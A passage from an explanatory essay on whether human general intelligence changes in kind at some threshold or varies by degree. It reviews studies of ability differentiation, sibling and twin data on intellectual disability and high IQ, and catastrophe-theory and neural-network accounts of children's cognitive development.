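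The researchers also simulated a population 10,000 times, using the same averages and correlations as the real one. Each time, they picked out the members with IQs of at least 125 and compared their strengths and weaknesses with those of the real gifted group. If gifted people had a different kind of mind, their profile might differ from what the correlations in the whole population predict. In young adults, the real and simulated profiles were very similar. From about age 50, the real group did better than predicted on visual puzzles, by up to six points. Toffalini and colleagues suggest that old people who remain exceptionally able may need good visual skills to live independently. Because this difference appears only in later life, it is unlikely to mark the line between general and non-general minds.

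This is modest evidence for the continuum view, and it concerns only one possible threshold, near the top of the scale. A threshold between the top and bottom halves of the population, or between a small group at the bottom and everyone else, would need a separate test.

### Do abilities hang together less at the top?

A MAXCOV curve can also slope steadily downward, with the highest covariance among the lowest scorers. Spearman noticed something like this in the 1920s, when he found that test scores correlated more strongly among children with learning difficulties than among ordinary schoolchildren. He compared the mind to a steam engine, in which doubling the coal does not double the speed. Psychologists call the pattern ability differentiation, or Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

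Some psychologists think this finding points to differences in kind. Kane, Oakland and Brand (2006) proposed that intelligence is qualitatively different in different populations, and examined the idea using factor analysis of a widely used American test. They objected to the common assumption that clever people simply have more of the same thing.

*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles, published across a hundred years, and found support for the pattern. But Korneev (2021) describes the effect as "not strong" and harder to detect than psychologists first supposed. Korneev also repeats a criticism that the meta-analysis left out recent studies that used newer statistical methods.

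Some large studies have found little or nothing. Arden and Plomin mention one that tested two samples of Danish military draftees, with more than 25,000 people in each, and found no support. In their own study they split the twins into a lower and a higher half at each age and calculated how much of the variation in test scores the first principal component captured. With one twin from each pair, the results were:

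| Age | Lower half | Higher half |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.9% | 42.3% |
| 9 | 53.3% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 50.6% |

The researchers split the children into two halves by their scores on a single test, then left that test out of the calculation. Splitting by total score would have distorted the correlations, because among children with similar totals, anyone who does better on one test must do worse on another. The general factor was a little stronger in the lower half in every comparison, but the difference was statistically significant only at age 7.

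The tests may also create the pattern. Most contain few questions that are hard for very able people, who therefore all score near the maximum. Differences between their scores come largely from careless mistakes, and a mistake on one test does not predict a mistake on another. *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"* (Fogarty and Stankov, 1995) compares this to ranking weightlifters with moderate weights. It argues that with heavier weights, the strong lifters' results would differ and the weak lifters would all fail.

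To test this, they gave 45 Australian boys aged 15 some harder tasks, such as following a sequence of tones while searching for shapes hidden in a drawing. Scores on these tasks correlated more strongly among the 25 high-ability boys than among the 20 low-ability ones, the reverse of Spearman's pattern. In a second experiment, with tests of perceptual speed that were easy for everyone, the correlations were the same in both groups. The samples are far too small to settle the matter, but the results show why different correlations don't necessarily mean that the two groups' minds work differently.

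### A larger study of children

The best recent evidence comes from *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025). They analysed data on 17,979 American children who took tests up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade, when they were about 11. The tests covered mathematics, reading, science, repeating numbers backwards (a measure of working memory), and sorting cards by a rule that changes.

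Instead of dividing the children into halves, Bardach and colleagues fitted a curve. In simplified form, it is:

score = a × g + b × g² + other influences

A given increase in *g* raises the score by the same amount at every level if *b* is zero, and by less at higher levels if *b* is negative. Of the 34 estimates of *b*, 26 were negative, six were not significantly different from zero and two were positive. Most were small. In fifth grade, for example, *b* was −0.12 for mathematics and practically zero for reading.

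They also separated the effect of ability from the effect of age. As the children grew older, the loadings on *g* showed no consistent trend, but the tests increasingly reflected abilities specific to one subject. For mathematics, the loading on the specific ability rose from about zero at the start of kindergarten to 0.18 in first grade and 0.41 in fourth grade. Bardach and colleagues think this is because children put effort into different subjects once they start school. If so, children can develop quite different patterns of ability just by learning different things.

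### Does a weakening general factor imply a dividing line?

It doesn't, because a gradual change in how strongly abilities correlate is just what one would expect if people differed by degree. Suppose that a person's score on any test equals either their general mental capacity or their skill at that kind of problem, whichever is lower. Take someone with a skill of 5 at vocabulary and 8 at puzzles:

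| General capacity | Vocabulary score | Puzzle score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 8 |

At low levels, extra capacity improves both scores. At higher levels it improves only the puzzle score, and above 8 it improves neither. In a population with many different combinations of skills, the general factor would weaken steadily as capacity rose, even though everyone's mind works the same way. Bardach and colleagues mention theories of this type, in which basic general processes limit low scorers more than high scorers.

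When studies find that the correlation between scores on different tests varies with ability, it is usually stronger among lower-scoring people. This also counts against the threshold view, because if people below the threshold relied on separate special-purpose skills, one might expect their scores to be less related than other people's. The evidence is not decisive, since a shared weakness, such as poor working memory, could lower all of a person's special skills together.

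A dividing line would be more plausible if the correlations stayed the same up to some level of ability and then changed abruptly. Most of these studies could not have detected such a change. Comparing two halves of a sample gives only two points, and the equation that Bardach and colleagues used can produce only a smooth bend. Korneev lists some better-suited methods. Local structural equation models estimate the correlations separately at each level of ability, so a sudden change would be visible. Factor mixture models test for hidden groups directly but, as with the early taxometric studies, a skewed distribution can be mistaken for a mixture of groups.

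If there is a separate group, it is most likely at the very bottom of the scale. Fogarty and Stankov note that Spearman's pattern seems to depend on very high correlations among people with extremely low scores. If a small share of the population had low scores on everything for a distinct reason, such as a genetic condition, the lowest slices would contain a mixture of that group and everyone else. That mixture would raise the correlations in those slices and nowhere else, by the same arithmetic that produces a peak in MAXCOV.

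## Does anything change in kind at very low or very high scores?

Intellectual disability is a lifelong difficulty with learning and reasoning that begins in childhood. Most people who have it score below 70 on IQ tests. If their low scores had causes that don't affect anyone else's scores, they would be a separate group, even though a graph of IQs shows no second peak. Researchers could use taxometric analysis to look for such a group in the test scores themselves, but looking at siblings' scores is simpler.

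### The sibling test

Thousands of common genetic differences each raise or lower IQ by a tiny amount, and a person may have a low score because they inherited unusually many that lower it. Their siblings have the same parents and usually grew up in the same home, so they should score below average too, though not by as much. But if the low score comes from something that affected only that child, such as a new mutation or a lack of oxygen at birth, the siblings should average about 100.

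Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture*, give a formula for the first case. If a person's score is a distance *d* from the average, their siblings' average distance is

½ × h² × d

where h² is the heritability, meaning the share of the variation in a population that goes with genetic differences. For someone with an IQ of 70, *d* is −30. Their siblings would average 85 if the heritability were 1, and 92.5 if it were 0.5. The formula leaves out the effects of a shared upbringing, which would bring the siblings' scores closer to 70.

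In a third case, a parent passes on a rare variant that has a large effect by itself. About half of the siblings inherit it, so their average may look much as it does in the first case, but their scores are more spread out.

| Cause of one person's extreme score | Siblings' scores |
|---|---|
| Many common genetic differences | One cluster, partway back to the average |
| A new mutation or an accident | Like everyone else's |
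| One rare inherited variant | About half near the extreme, the rest like everyone else's |

### Mild and severe intellectual disability

In 1938 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose suggested that most intellectual disability is the low end of ordinary variation, but that severe disability is not. Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues tested this in *Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum* (2016), using conscription records from Sweden and Israel. Sweden tested 3 million men at 18, and Israel tested 2.1 million men and women at 17. Both armies scored intelligence from 1 to 9, with an average a little above 5.

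The researchers counted people with the lowest possible score, about 3 per cent of the population, as having mild disability. They used medical diagnoses to identify severe disability, which affects fewer than 0.5 per cent of people and means an IQ of no more than about 35. The table shows how the brothers of people in each group scored, with rough IQ equivalents in brackets.

| | Sweden | Israel |
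|---|---|---|
| All brothers | 5.10 (100) | 5.49 (100) |
| Brothers of people with mild disability | 3.31 (86) | 3.36 (84) |
| Brothers of people with severe disability | 5.17 (101) | 4.90 (95) |

The brothers of people with mild disability scored a little under halfway from the average down to their siblings' scores, as one would expect if mild disability is part of ordinary variation. The brothers of people with severe disability had an average IQ between 95 and 101. If severe disability were also part of ordinary variation, the brothers of someone with an IQ of 35 would average about 71.

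Reichenberg and colleagues describe the brothers of people with severe disability as indistinguishable from the general population. This is true of the Swedish brothers, but the Israeli brothers scored about 4.5 IQ points below average. In a sample of 297, that gap is about five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is probably real. Some severe disability may therefore run in families, though far less than the ordinary pattern would predict.

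Twins gave further evidence about mild disability. The identical twins of Swedish men with the lowest score averaged 1.96, and the fraternal twins averaged 2.78. From this difference the researchers estimated that genes account for 46 per cent of the gap between the mild group and everyone else, close to the 55 per cent heritability they found across the whole range of scores. They point out that a large difference between such percentages, like the one for severe disability, shows that the causes differ, but that similar percentages don't prove the causes are the same.

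There are also too many people with severe disability for a bell curve to explain. In *Familial risk and heritability of intellectual disability*, Lichtenstein, Tideman and colleagues (2022) found that 37,787 of the 4,165,785 people born in Sweden between 1973 and 2013, or 0.9 per cent, had a diagnosis of intellectual disability. The disability was severe or profound in about a tenth of these cases, according to *The origins of intellectual disability* (2022), a commentary by the geneticist Robert Plomin. That is about one person in 1,100. On a bell curve, only about one person in 136,000 would have an IQ below 35. IQ tests are not accurate at this level, but that could hardly explain a hundredfold difference.

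### Where the division blurs

The Swedish family records also show that the division between mild and severe disability is not entirely clean. Lichtenstein and colleagues calculated how much more likely the siblings of people with intellectual disability were to have one themselves, compared with the siblings of people without:

| Severity | Siblings' risk, compared with other people's |
|---|---|
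| Mild | 9.2 times |
| Moderate | 8.1 times |
| Severe | 6.8 times |
| Profound | 5.9 times |

The risk falls steadily as severity increases, but it never suddenly drops to normal. This pattern is compatible with the brothers' scores in the earlier study. If 0.9 per cent of people have an intellectual disability, a risk 5.9 times as high is only about 5 per cent, and the other 95 per cent of siblings could easily have an average IQ near 100. The earlier study also left out any brother who had a severe disability.

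Much severe disability does seem to start with a new mutation. Wright (2013) reports that two sequencing studies found such mutations in about half of the people with severe disability who had no larger genetic disruption. New mutations may also help explain a result that puzzles Plomin. When one twin in the Swedish records had an intellectual disability, the other did too in 73 per cent of identical pairs but only 9 per cent of fraternal pairs. A mutation that arises in a sperm or egg cell affects both identical twins but only one of a fraternal pair.

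Urpa, Kurki and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for the additivity of rare and common variant burden*, recruited 1,096 people in northern Finland who had an intellectual or developmental disability with no known cause. About half had a mild intellectual disability. The researchers looked for rare, damaging variants in genes already linked to intellectual disability, and found a likely cause in 32 per cent of people with moderate to profound disability and 24 per cent of those with mild or unspecified disability. They also calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many common variants. On average, people with mild and more severe disability both had lower polygenic scores for cognitive ability than the general population, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

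A rare variant and a low polygenic score each appeared to make disability more likely by about the same factor with or without the other. So the common variants that make one healthy adult score slightly higher than another also seem to matter in people with a damaging mutation. The evidence is weaker for severe disability, because the sample included few people who had it and left out anyone whose doctors already knew the cause.

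### A different cause is not a missing faculty

The sibling test shows why someone's score is low, but not what their mind can do, so it doesn't show that people with severe disability are the non-generalists that the threshold view predicts.

Many human traits have unusual causes at their extremes. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* (Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 traits in up to 369,132 British people, including blood measurements, body size and cognitive measures. In the middle of the range, polygenic scores, which add up the effects of common genetic variants, rose in a straight line with the trait. In the highest or lowest 1 per cent, the scores were often closer to average than the line predicted, which suggests that something other than common variants had pushed these people to the extreme. Sixty-eight of the traits departed from the line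 at one or both ends. Rare variants explained part of the effect, and simulations suggested that natural selection had kept large-effect variants rare.

Mutations in the gene *ACAN* usually make people short. People who are short because of these mutations differ from most short people in the cause of their height, but they don't lack a faculty that taller people have. Similarly, a mutation could slow learning or reduce working memory without removing an all-or-nothing ability.

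The effects of these mutations also vary in degree. *Advances in understanding* (2016), a review of the genetics of intellectual disability, reports that single-gene causes can lead to anything from mild to severe disability. *The impact of social-environmental factors on IQ in syndromic intellectual developmental disabilities* notes that some people have an average IQ despite carrying a variant that usually causes disability. If such a variant simply eliminated general intelligence, the people who carry it should not differ so much.

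The genetic evidence can't rule out that many different injuries might damage the same faculty, some completely and others only in part. Researchers would have to study what people with severe disabilities can learn and how they learn it. Ordinary IQ tests are little help because many of these people get the lowest possible score. Even if some of them did lack a general faculty, it would not follow that anyone else does. Nine in ten people with an intellectual disability have a mild or moderate one, and many of those with mild disabilities live independently.

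### High scores

A few very clever people may have a different kind of mind. The psychologist David Lykken proposed that genius comes from rare combinations of genes that have an effect only when they occur together. Identical twins share all these combinations, but fraternal twins rarely do, because each inherits a different mixture of their parents' genes. If Lykken is right, identical twins should be more than twice as similar as fraternal twins.

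Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking positively*, looked for this in the same Swedish military records. They studied the men with the highest possible score, about 5 per cent of the total, whose IQs were above about 125. Their method, DeFries–Fulker analysis, measures how much closer to the average the twins of an extreme group score. The top group scored 1.98 standard deviations above average. Their identical twins scored 1.39 above, their fraternal twins 0.95 and their other brothers 0.81.

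Dividing by 1.98 shows that identical twins kept 70 per cent of the top group's advantage and fraternal twins 48 per cent. Identical twins share all of their genetic differences and fraternal twins about half, so the gap of 22 percentage points represents half of the genetic effect. Doubling it suggests that genes account for 44 per cent of the top group's advantage. A regression that used all 6,235 twin pairs gave 40 per cent. Shakeshaft and colleagues argue that this genetic share would be zero if high scores and ordinary differences had unrelated genetic causes. They also found no sign of Lykken's special combinations, because the 70 per cent for identical twins is much less than twice the 48 per cent for fraternal twins.

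The family figures are also evidence against a single powerful gene, which this argument might not rule out because a twin who inherited it would score highly too. If such a gene explained the high scores, about half of the top group's brothers and nearly all of their identical twins should also have been in the top group. The actual figures were 21 per cent and 45 per cent. Ordinary variation would put about 18 per cent of the brothers in the top group, if scores follow a bell curve and brothers' scores correlate at about 0.4.

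Heritability was somewhat lower in the top group than across the whole range of scores, where it was 58 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (28 to 52 for the top group and 53 to 63 for the whole range) do not overlap. Upbringing and other influences that twins share accounted for 37 per cent of the top group's advantage, compared with 22 per cent of the differences across the whole range. If this discrepancy is real, family background may matter more at the top, which isn't what one would expect from a special genetic mechanism.

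An IQ of 125 is also far below what most people mean by genius. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton reserved the word "eminent" for the top one person in 4,000. Shakeshaft and colleagues estimate that a country would need 80 million people to have only 200 pairs of twins above that level, so twin studies are unlikely ever to test that range.

### Does extra ability stop helping?

Ability could vary smoothly and its effects could still have a threshold. Some people believe that above a certain level, more intelligence makes no difference to how well a person studies or works. The alternative is that more intelligence always helps.

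Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011), in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, compared the two ideas in four large data sets, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?* One data set compared admission test scores with first-year grades for more than 150,000 students at 110 American colleges. Another compared aptitude scores with job performance for more than 5,000 soldiers. The other two followed students from high school tests to college grades. In all four, performance rose with ability over the whole range. The link was commonly stronger at the top than at the bottom, which is the opposite of what the "good enough" idea predicts.

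A steeper line at the top does not necessarily mean that ability matters more there, because a test publisher could straighten the line by spacing the high scores further apart. The lack of a plateau is a firmer result, because no change in spacing can make a flat line rise. But that result may not apply to people with low ability, since everyone in these samples had already got into college or the army.

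Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies decision-making, describes similar results from a wider range of people. Brown and colleagues (2021) used data on 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Where IQ was related to life outcomes, the relationship was almost always linear, and any curves were too slight to matter in practice.

The same seems to be true among very able people. In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams quotes research by David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and two colleagues on adolescents in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning. Differences in general ability within this group predicted how much they had achieved decades later in education, work and creative fields. Their pattern of strengths, such as being better with words than numbers, predicted which field they succeeded in.

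Income may be an exception. Big Think reports a Swedish study in which the very highest earners were no more intelligent than people who earned somewhat less. But the study sorted people by income and compared their ability, and sorting them by ability and comparing their income might give a different result. Inherited wealth, luck or choice of industry may decide who gets the largest salaries, even if extra ability still raises pay on average.

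### Creativity and an IQ of 120

Even if creativity rose with IQ in a straight line, the two would correlate less strongly among people with IQs above 120 than among people below it. This weaker correlation is the usual evidence for a popular version of the "good enough" idea, that creativity depends on intelligence only up to an IQ of about 120, but it does not by itself show a threshold. If the relationship were linear and the correlation were 0.30 in the whole population, it would be about 0.26 below 120 and only about 0.13 above. People in the upper group have similar IQs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points instead of 15, so other influences account for more of the differences in creativity between them.

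Jauk and colleagues (2013) used a better method, which was to look for a bend in the line relating IQ to creativity. With a lenient standard of originality (two original ideas), they found a bend near an IQ of 100. With a stricter one (many original ideas), the bend was near 120. They found no bend for creative achievement in real life. The figure of 120 therefore depends on the standard chosen, much like the vocabulary thresholds for reading. These bends also give little support to the threshold view, which predicts that something begins at a certain level of intelligence. In this study, originality rose with IQ below the bend and levelled off above it.

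## Does children's thinking change by jumps or by degrees?

If everyone crosses a threshold in childhood, comparing adults will not reveal it. Researchers have to test children at different ages to see whether their thinking improves steadily or changes suddenly.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought children's thinking changes in kind several times. In his theory, babies under two know the world through their senses and movements. From two to about seven, children can use words and mental images, but appearances easily mislead them. They then learn to reason logically about real objects and, from about eleven, about abstract and hypothetical cases (though some adults fail tests of this). Piaget believed each stage reorganises thought as a whole, so a child who enters the third stage should gain a logic that applies to number, weight, volume and much else at about the same time. If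 he was right, childhood contains something close to a threshold in general intelligence.

The best-known test of the third stage is whether a child understands conservation, the idea that an amount stays the same when its shape changes. A researcher shows a child two equal balls of clay, rolls one into a sausage and asks whether they still weigh the same. Young children typically answer that the sausage is heavier. If the researcher pours water into a narrower glass, the children think there is more water because the level is higher. They get these questions wrong more often than they would if they were guessing.

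### How gradual causes can produce a sudden change

Psychologists argued for decades about whether children's thinking makes sudden transitions, partly because they had no precise definition of one. In 1992 the psychologists Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar took a definition from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual changes in causes can have abrupt effects.

In his textbook, the Santa Fe Institute's *Complex systems research in Psychology*, Van der Maas demonstrates the idea with a business card. If you hold the card upright and push it sideways, it bends smoothly and springs back when you let go. If you also squeeze it from top and bottom, it bows to one side, and you can't get it to rest in the middle. A gentle push against the bow now does very little, but a slightly harder one makes the card snap to the other side, where it stays after you stop pushing.

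The cusp model describes this as a ball rolling in a landscape. The height of the ground at position X is

V = ¼X⁴ − ½bX² − aX

where *a* is the sideways push and *b* is the squeeze. The ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero:

X³ − bX − a = 0

If *b* is zero or negative, there is only one valley, and it moves smoothly as *a* changes. If *b* is positive, there can be two valleys with a ridge between them. One of the valleys disappears when 27a² = 4b³, and a ball in that valley then rolls into the other. For *b* = 3, this happens when *a* is 2 or −2. The table shows where the ball rests as *a* changes slowly.

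| a | b = −3 | b = 3, a rising | b = 3, a falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.82 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −0.32 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.32 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

In van der Maas and Molenaar's *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (1995), the ball's position represents a child's score on conservation problems. The two causes are the child's mental capacity and how misleading the problem looks. The push, *a*, depends on the difference between them, and the squeeze, *b*, on their sum. When the child's capacity is low and the problem isn't very misleading, the child guesses. When both causes are high, the child has two stable ways of answering, one wrong and one right, and a small increase in capacity can tip the child from one to the other. Van der Maas and Molenaar call this version preliminary because they had little evidence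 that capacity was the right cause to choose.

The model predicts several signs that don't depend on that choice. If many children take a test once, their scores should form two peaks with few scores in between, because intermediate states are unstable. A child who takes the test repeatedly should jump from the low group to the high one.

Two further signs appear when the causes change. The first is divergence. As *b* rises, one valley splits into two, so children who start out nearly alike can end up far apart. The second is hysteresis, which means the jump should lag behind its cause by an amount that depends on the direction of change. In the table, the ball jumps up only when *a* has risen to 2 and down only when *a* has fallen to −2.

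The lag is much better evidence than the jump, because a child who improves quickly but smoothly will also seem to jump if the tests are a few weeks apart. The scores of a sample of such children would also have two peaks, because a single test would catch few of them halfway. In principle, a researcher could tell the difference by holding the cause fixed partway through the change. A smooth learner would stay at a middling score, while a child in the middle of a jump would move on to a high or low one. Researchers can't do this with a child's development, but they can make a problem gradually more misleading and then gradually less so, and see whether the child's answers lag behind the changes in the problem.

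### Sudden changes on conservation problems

To observe the change as it happened, van der Maas and Molenaar put computers in four classrooms and gave 101 children, aged 6 to 10, a conservation test 11 times in seven months. Thirty-one children used both the wrong strategy (choosing the higher water level) and the right one at some point. Of these, 24 switched sharply between two sessions, within about three weeks. One child switched during a pause of about 30 seconds in the middle of a session. The scores of the other 70 children hardly changed.

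Some children do change their answers very quickly, but the evidence of a lag was weak. The researchers rolled a ball of clay into sausages of 10, 20, 40 and 80 centimetres, then shortened it again in the same steps. At each step, they asked 65 children to compare its weight with that of an unrolled ball. Forty-three answered correctly throughout. Only 11 response patterns looked like a lag or a jump, and some of those were switches from one wrong answer to another. The researchers considered the results inconclusive.

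### The balance scale

A stronger test used a balance scale with pegs at different distances from the centre. The child sees some weights on each side and predicts which side will go down. The American psychologist Robert Siegler had found that children's answers mostly fit one of four rules. Children who follow Rule I consider only the number of weights. Those who follow Rule II also consider distance, but only if the numbers are equal. Those who follow Rule III always consider both, but have no consistent way to decide when the two conflict. The few people who follow Rule IV correctly multiply weight by distance.

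Jansen and van der Maas, in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001), looked for a sudden change from Rule I to Rule II in two experiments, with 314 and 302 children aged 6 to 10. They reported four of the five signs of such a change (two peaks, a sparse middle region, sudden jumps and a lag) but not the fifth, divergence. They had expected clearer peaks with five weights on each side than with one, because five would be harder to ignore. The scores were much the same. They concluded that the four signs strongly support a discontinuous change.

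Schapiro and McClelland's *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009) breaks down the results of the first experiment. The experiment began with a five-question test on which a child following Rule I would get 1 question right and a child following Rule II would get 4. About 52 per cent of the children scored 1 and 24 per cent scored 4, while only 13 per cent scored 2 or 3.

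The test itself may have sharpened these peaks, because three of the five questions were the same type, with equal weights placed at unequal distances. Questions of about equal difficulty can split people into two clusters even if their ability varies smoothly. Defending their own conservation test against this objection, Van der Maas and Molenaar argue that other tests made of equally difficult right-or-wrong questions produce a single peak. This is reasonable, but near-copies of one question will separate children more sharply than most tests do.

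To look for the lag, the researchers asked nine questions in a row with equal weights on both sides. The difference in distance grew from one question to the next, then shrank again. A child who had ignored distance might notice it once the difference became large enough. Of the 314 children, 26 began to answer correctly partway through and kept doing so to the end, which counted as a sudden jump. Another seven showed the lag that the cusp model predicts, switching back to wrong answers only at a smaller difference than the one at which they had switched to right ones. Eleven more switched back at the same difference, as one would expect if they simply found large differences easier to notice.

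Seven children out of 314 is not many, although the model predicts a lag only in children who are close to changing. Nine children showed the jump pattern in a control series where the distances stayed the same and only the colour of the weights changed, so some children may have jumped just because they had seen the same sort of question several times.

### Analogies

Analogy problems are closer than balance-scale problems to what people usually mean by general reasoning, and many intelligence tests include similar puzzles. A typical problem is "small triangle is to large triangle as small circle is to what?" Children who do well apply the relation between the triangles and draw a large circle, while those who do badly often draw something that resembles the small circle.

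Hosenfeld, van der Maas and van den Boom, in *Detecting bimodality in the analogical reasoning performance of elementary school children* (1997), reanalysed six sets of scores to see whether the children fell into two groups. In the largest set, with 222 children, a two-group model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the distribution of scores, and a one-group model for 20 per cent. About a quarter of the children belonged to a group that solved 11 per cent of the problems, and the rest belonged to a group that solved 80 per cent.

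The comparison makes the two-group model look better than it should. In the one-group model, every child had the same chance of solving a problem, although the children came from second, fourth and sixth grades. That model would have failed even if the children had differed smoothly in ability. Hosenfeld and colleagues also tried bell curves, which allow more variation within a group, and found the same trends. The graph of scores shows a gap, with many children solving either none of the ten problems or at least six. But in two of the six data sets, three groups fitted better than two.

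The same researchers then gave 80 children aged 6 to 8 an analogies test eight times in six months. *Indicators of discontinuous change in the development of analogical reasoning* (1997) reports strong evidence of two peaks in the distribution of scores, weaker evidence of a gap between them, and sudden jumps in some children's scores. Around the time of a jump, children temporarily became slower and less consistent. The slowdown is useful evidence because a child who was just getting better at the old method would have little reason to slow down. The researchers interpreted the jumps as a change of strategy, which is a threshold in mechanism, but only for one kind of problem.

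### Several strategies at once

Siegler came to reject the idea that children climb a staircase, one rule at a time, though his four rules might suggest it. Science News' *Learning in Waves* describes his argument that the staircase appears only because researchers average away the variation in what each child does. When researchers watch individual children closely over many problems, they find each child using several strategies at once, a pattern Siegler calls overlapping waves. A child may count on her fingers for one sum and remember the answer to the next, and over the following months she relies more on memory and less on her fingers. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) found support for this pattern with a statistical model of how children's strategies changed as they learned to multiply.

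Overlapping strategies can hide a sharp change in how a child thinks. Suppose an old strategy gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and a new one 90 per cent. A child who uses the new strategy on a quarter of the problems will get 37.5 per cent right, rising to 55 per cent when she uses it on half of them and 72.5 per cent when she uses it on three quarters. Her score rises smoothly, even though she uses either the old strategy or the new one on every problem.

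Siegler's finding therefore counts against the idea that a new way of thinking takes over the whole mind once it appears, but it doesn't show that the strategies themselves differ only by degree. The conservation study suggests that the overlap can be brief for some problems, since most of the children who switched did so between one session and the next. However, van der Maas writes in his Santa Fe Institute textbook that he has often looked for separate peaks in children's arithmetic scores and has never found anything convincing.

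### A vocabulary spurt with no change in learning

A sudden improvement can also occur when nothing about the learner has changed. Children start learning words much faster during their second year. Some psychologists have attributed this to a new insight, such as realising that things have names. McMurray, in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (2007), shows that no such insight is needed to explain it.

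McMurray simulated a child learning 10,000 words. At each step every word gained one point, and the child learned a word when its points reached a certain total, which was higher for harder words. The simulated child learned 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and another 3,966 in the next 600. The rate rose from about 0.6 words per step to 6.6, although every word still gained one point per step.

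The spurt happens because the words differ in difficulty. A few are very easy and many more are moderately hard, so a large number are learned at around the same time. McMurray shows that learning must speed up whenever a child learns many words in parallel and there are fewer easy words than harder ones. In another simulation, the spurt still occurred even though each new word made the remaining words harder to learn.

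Real children may still have a naming insight, but the vocabulary spurt is not evidence for one, because it would happen anyway. The same reasoning applies to other skills that people learn in parallel, so a period of rapid progress in a child is weak evidence of a new mental mechanism.

### A network that changes in small steps

McMurray's simulation produces a spurt, but not the lag that supporters of the cusp model consider their best evidence. Schapiro and McClelland tested whether a system that learns by small steps could produce the lag too, using a neural network, a program made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The network received the number of weights on each side of a balance scale and their distance from the centre. It then predicted which side would fall, or that the scale would balance.

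The network was given no rules and learned only from examples. For each problem, a standard procedure compared the network's output with the right answer and adjusted every connection slightly. The training set contained all 625 combinations of one to five weights at one of five distances on each side, plus nine extra copies of every problem in which the distances were equal. Because of the extra copies, the network learned to use weight before distance, as children do. The researchers tested it after each pass through the training set and treated each test as if a different child had taken it.

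The basic version, which McClelland had designed in 1989, already produced two peaks with fewer scores between them. It could not produce a jump or a lag during a test, because nothing in it changed while it answered questions. Schapiro and McClelland therefore added random noise and let the network adjust its attention to weight and distance after each answer. Each adjustment pushed the output further in the direction it already leaned, such as toward "left side down". A network that had just begun to respond to distance could then keep doing so when the difference shrank.

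The table compares 30 of these networks, tested 1,680 times in all, with the children in the first balance-scale experiment.

| | Children | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 2 or 3 on the first short test | 12.8% | 19.8% |
| Jumped and did not switch back | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Switched back after a lag | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Switched back at the same distance | 3.5% | 5.5% |

The networks don't match the children perfectly, because they made large leaps much less often. The children took a second short test after the nine questions designed to detect the lag, and 54 who had scored 1 on the first short test did better on the second. Of these, 31 moved up to 2 or 3, and 23 went straight to 4 or 5. Among the networks, 65 tests showed such an improvement, but only 7 went straight to 4 and none to 5. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may discover an explicit rule, though they think most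 change by degrees.

*Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (van Rijn and colleagues, 2003) describes a rival computer model that starts from the opposite assumption and uses rules. As Schapiro and McClelland explain, the model either takes distance into account or ignores it completely, depending on whether the difference is noticeable enough. It can produce the same three patterns, but its designers did not check whether it produces them as often as children do.

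Schapiro and McClelland showed that the signs can appear without a real jump, so children's answers don't settle whether their thinking has jumped, even when all four signs are present. But gradual training doesn't rule out a real jump either. The causes in the cusp model also change smoothly, and *Modelling cognitive developmental transitions in neural networks* (2007) describes a different type of network that does go through abrupt transitions of the kind found in catastrophe theory.

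### One task or all of thinking?

Each jump in these studies, even if real, concerns a single kind of problem, but under Piaget's theory a new stage should improve a child's reasoning about many things together. Van der Maas, who set out to prove the theory, notes in the Santa Fe Institute textbook that children seem to learn a particular conservation task rather suddenly, but may learn conservation of volume two years after conservation of number. He calls this gap inconsistent with the stage theory. Similarly, according to Hosenfeld and colleagues, children master different types of analogy at different ages.

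Whether a child's overall reasoning seems to jump depends more on when the individual skills arrive than on how suddenly each one does. Imagine that a child acquires 120 reasoning skills between the ages of 5 and 11, each overnight. If the skills arrive at random times, the child gains about 20 a year, and a test that samples all of them will show steady improvement. If most arrive in the same month, the test will show a leap. Only the leap would look like a threshold in general intelligence, and the evidence on conservation looks more like steady improvement.

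Some psychologists still defend broad changes. *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span* (2017), by Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, proposes four cycles of development that begin at birth and at about 2, 6 and 11, close to the ages at which Piaget's stages begin. In each cycle a new form of thought becomes dominant. Between 6 and 11, for example, children begin to organise what they know with general rules. The paper reports eight studies of people aged 4 to 85 in which different mental processes became closely tied to the general factor at different ages.

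This supports the idea that children's thinking changes broadly, but not that it changes suddenly. Demetriou and colleagues treat the ages as idealised, expect large differences between children, and say that older forms of thought remain available after new ones appear. The processes associated with the general factor can also change without a leap in ability. Under their theory, a child could take years to move from one form of thought to the next and use both in the meantime.

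The threshold view could still be right if the important change comes earlier. Nearly all the children in the conservation, balance-scale and analogy studies were at least five years old. They could already talk, follow a researcher's instructions and reason about pictures of objects they had never handled. If a general ability to learn and reason appears suddenly in infancy, these children were too old for the studies to detect the change.

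## Are there adults who never acquire general reasoning?

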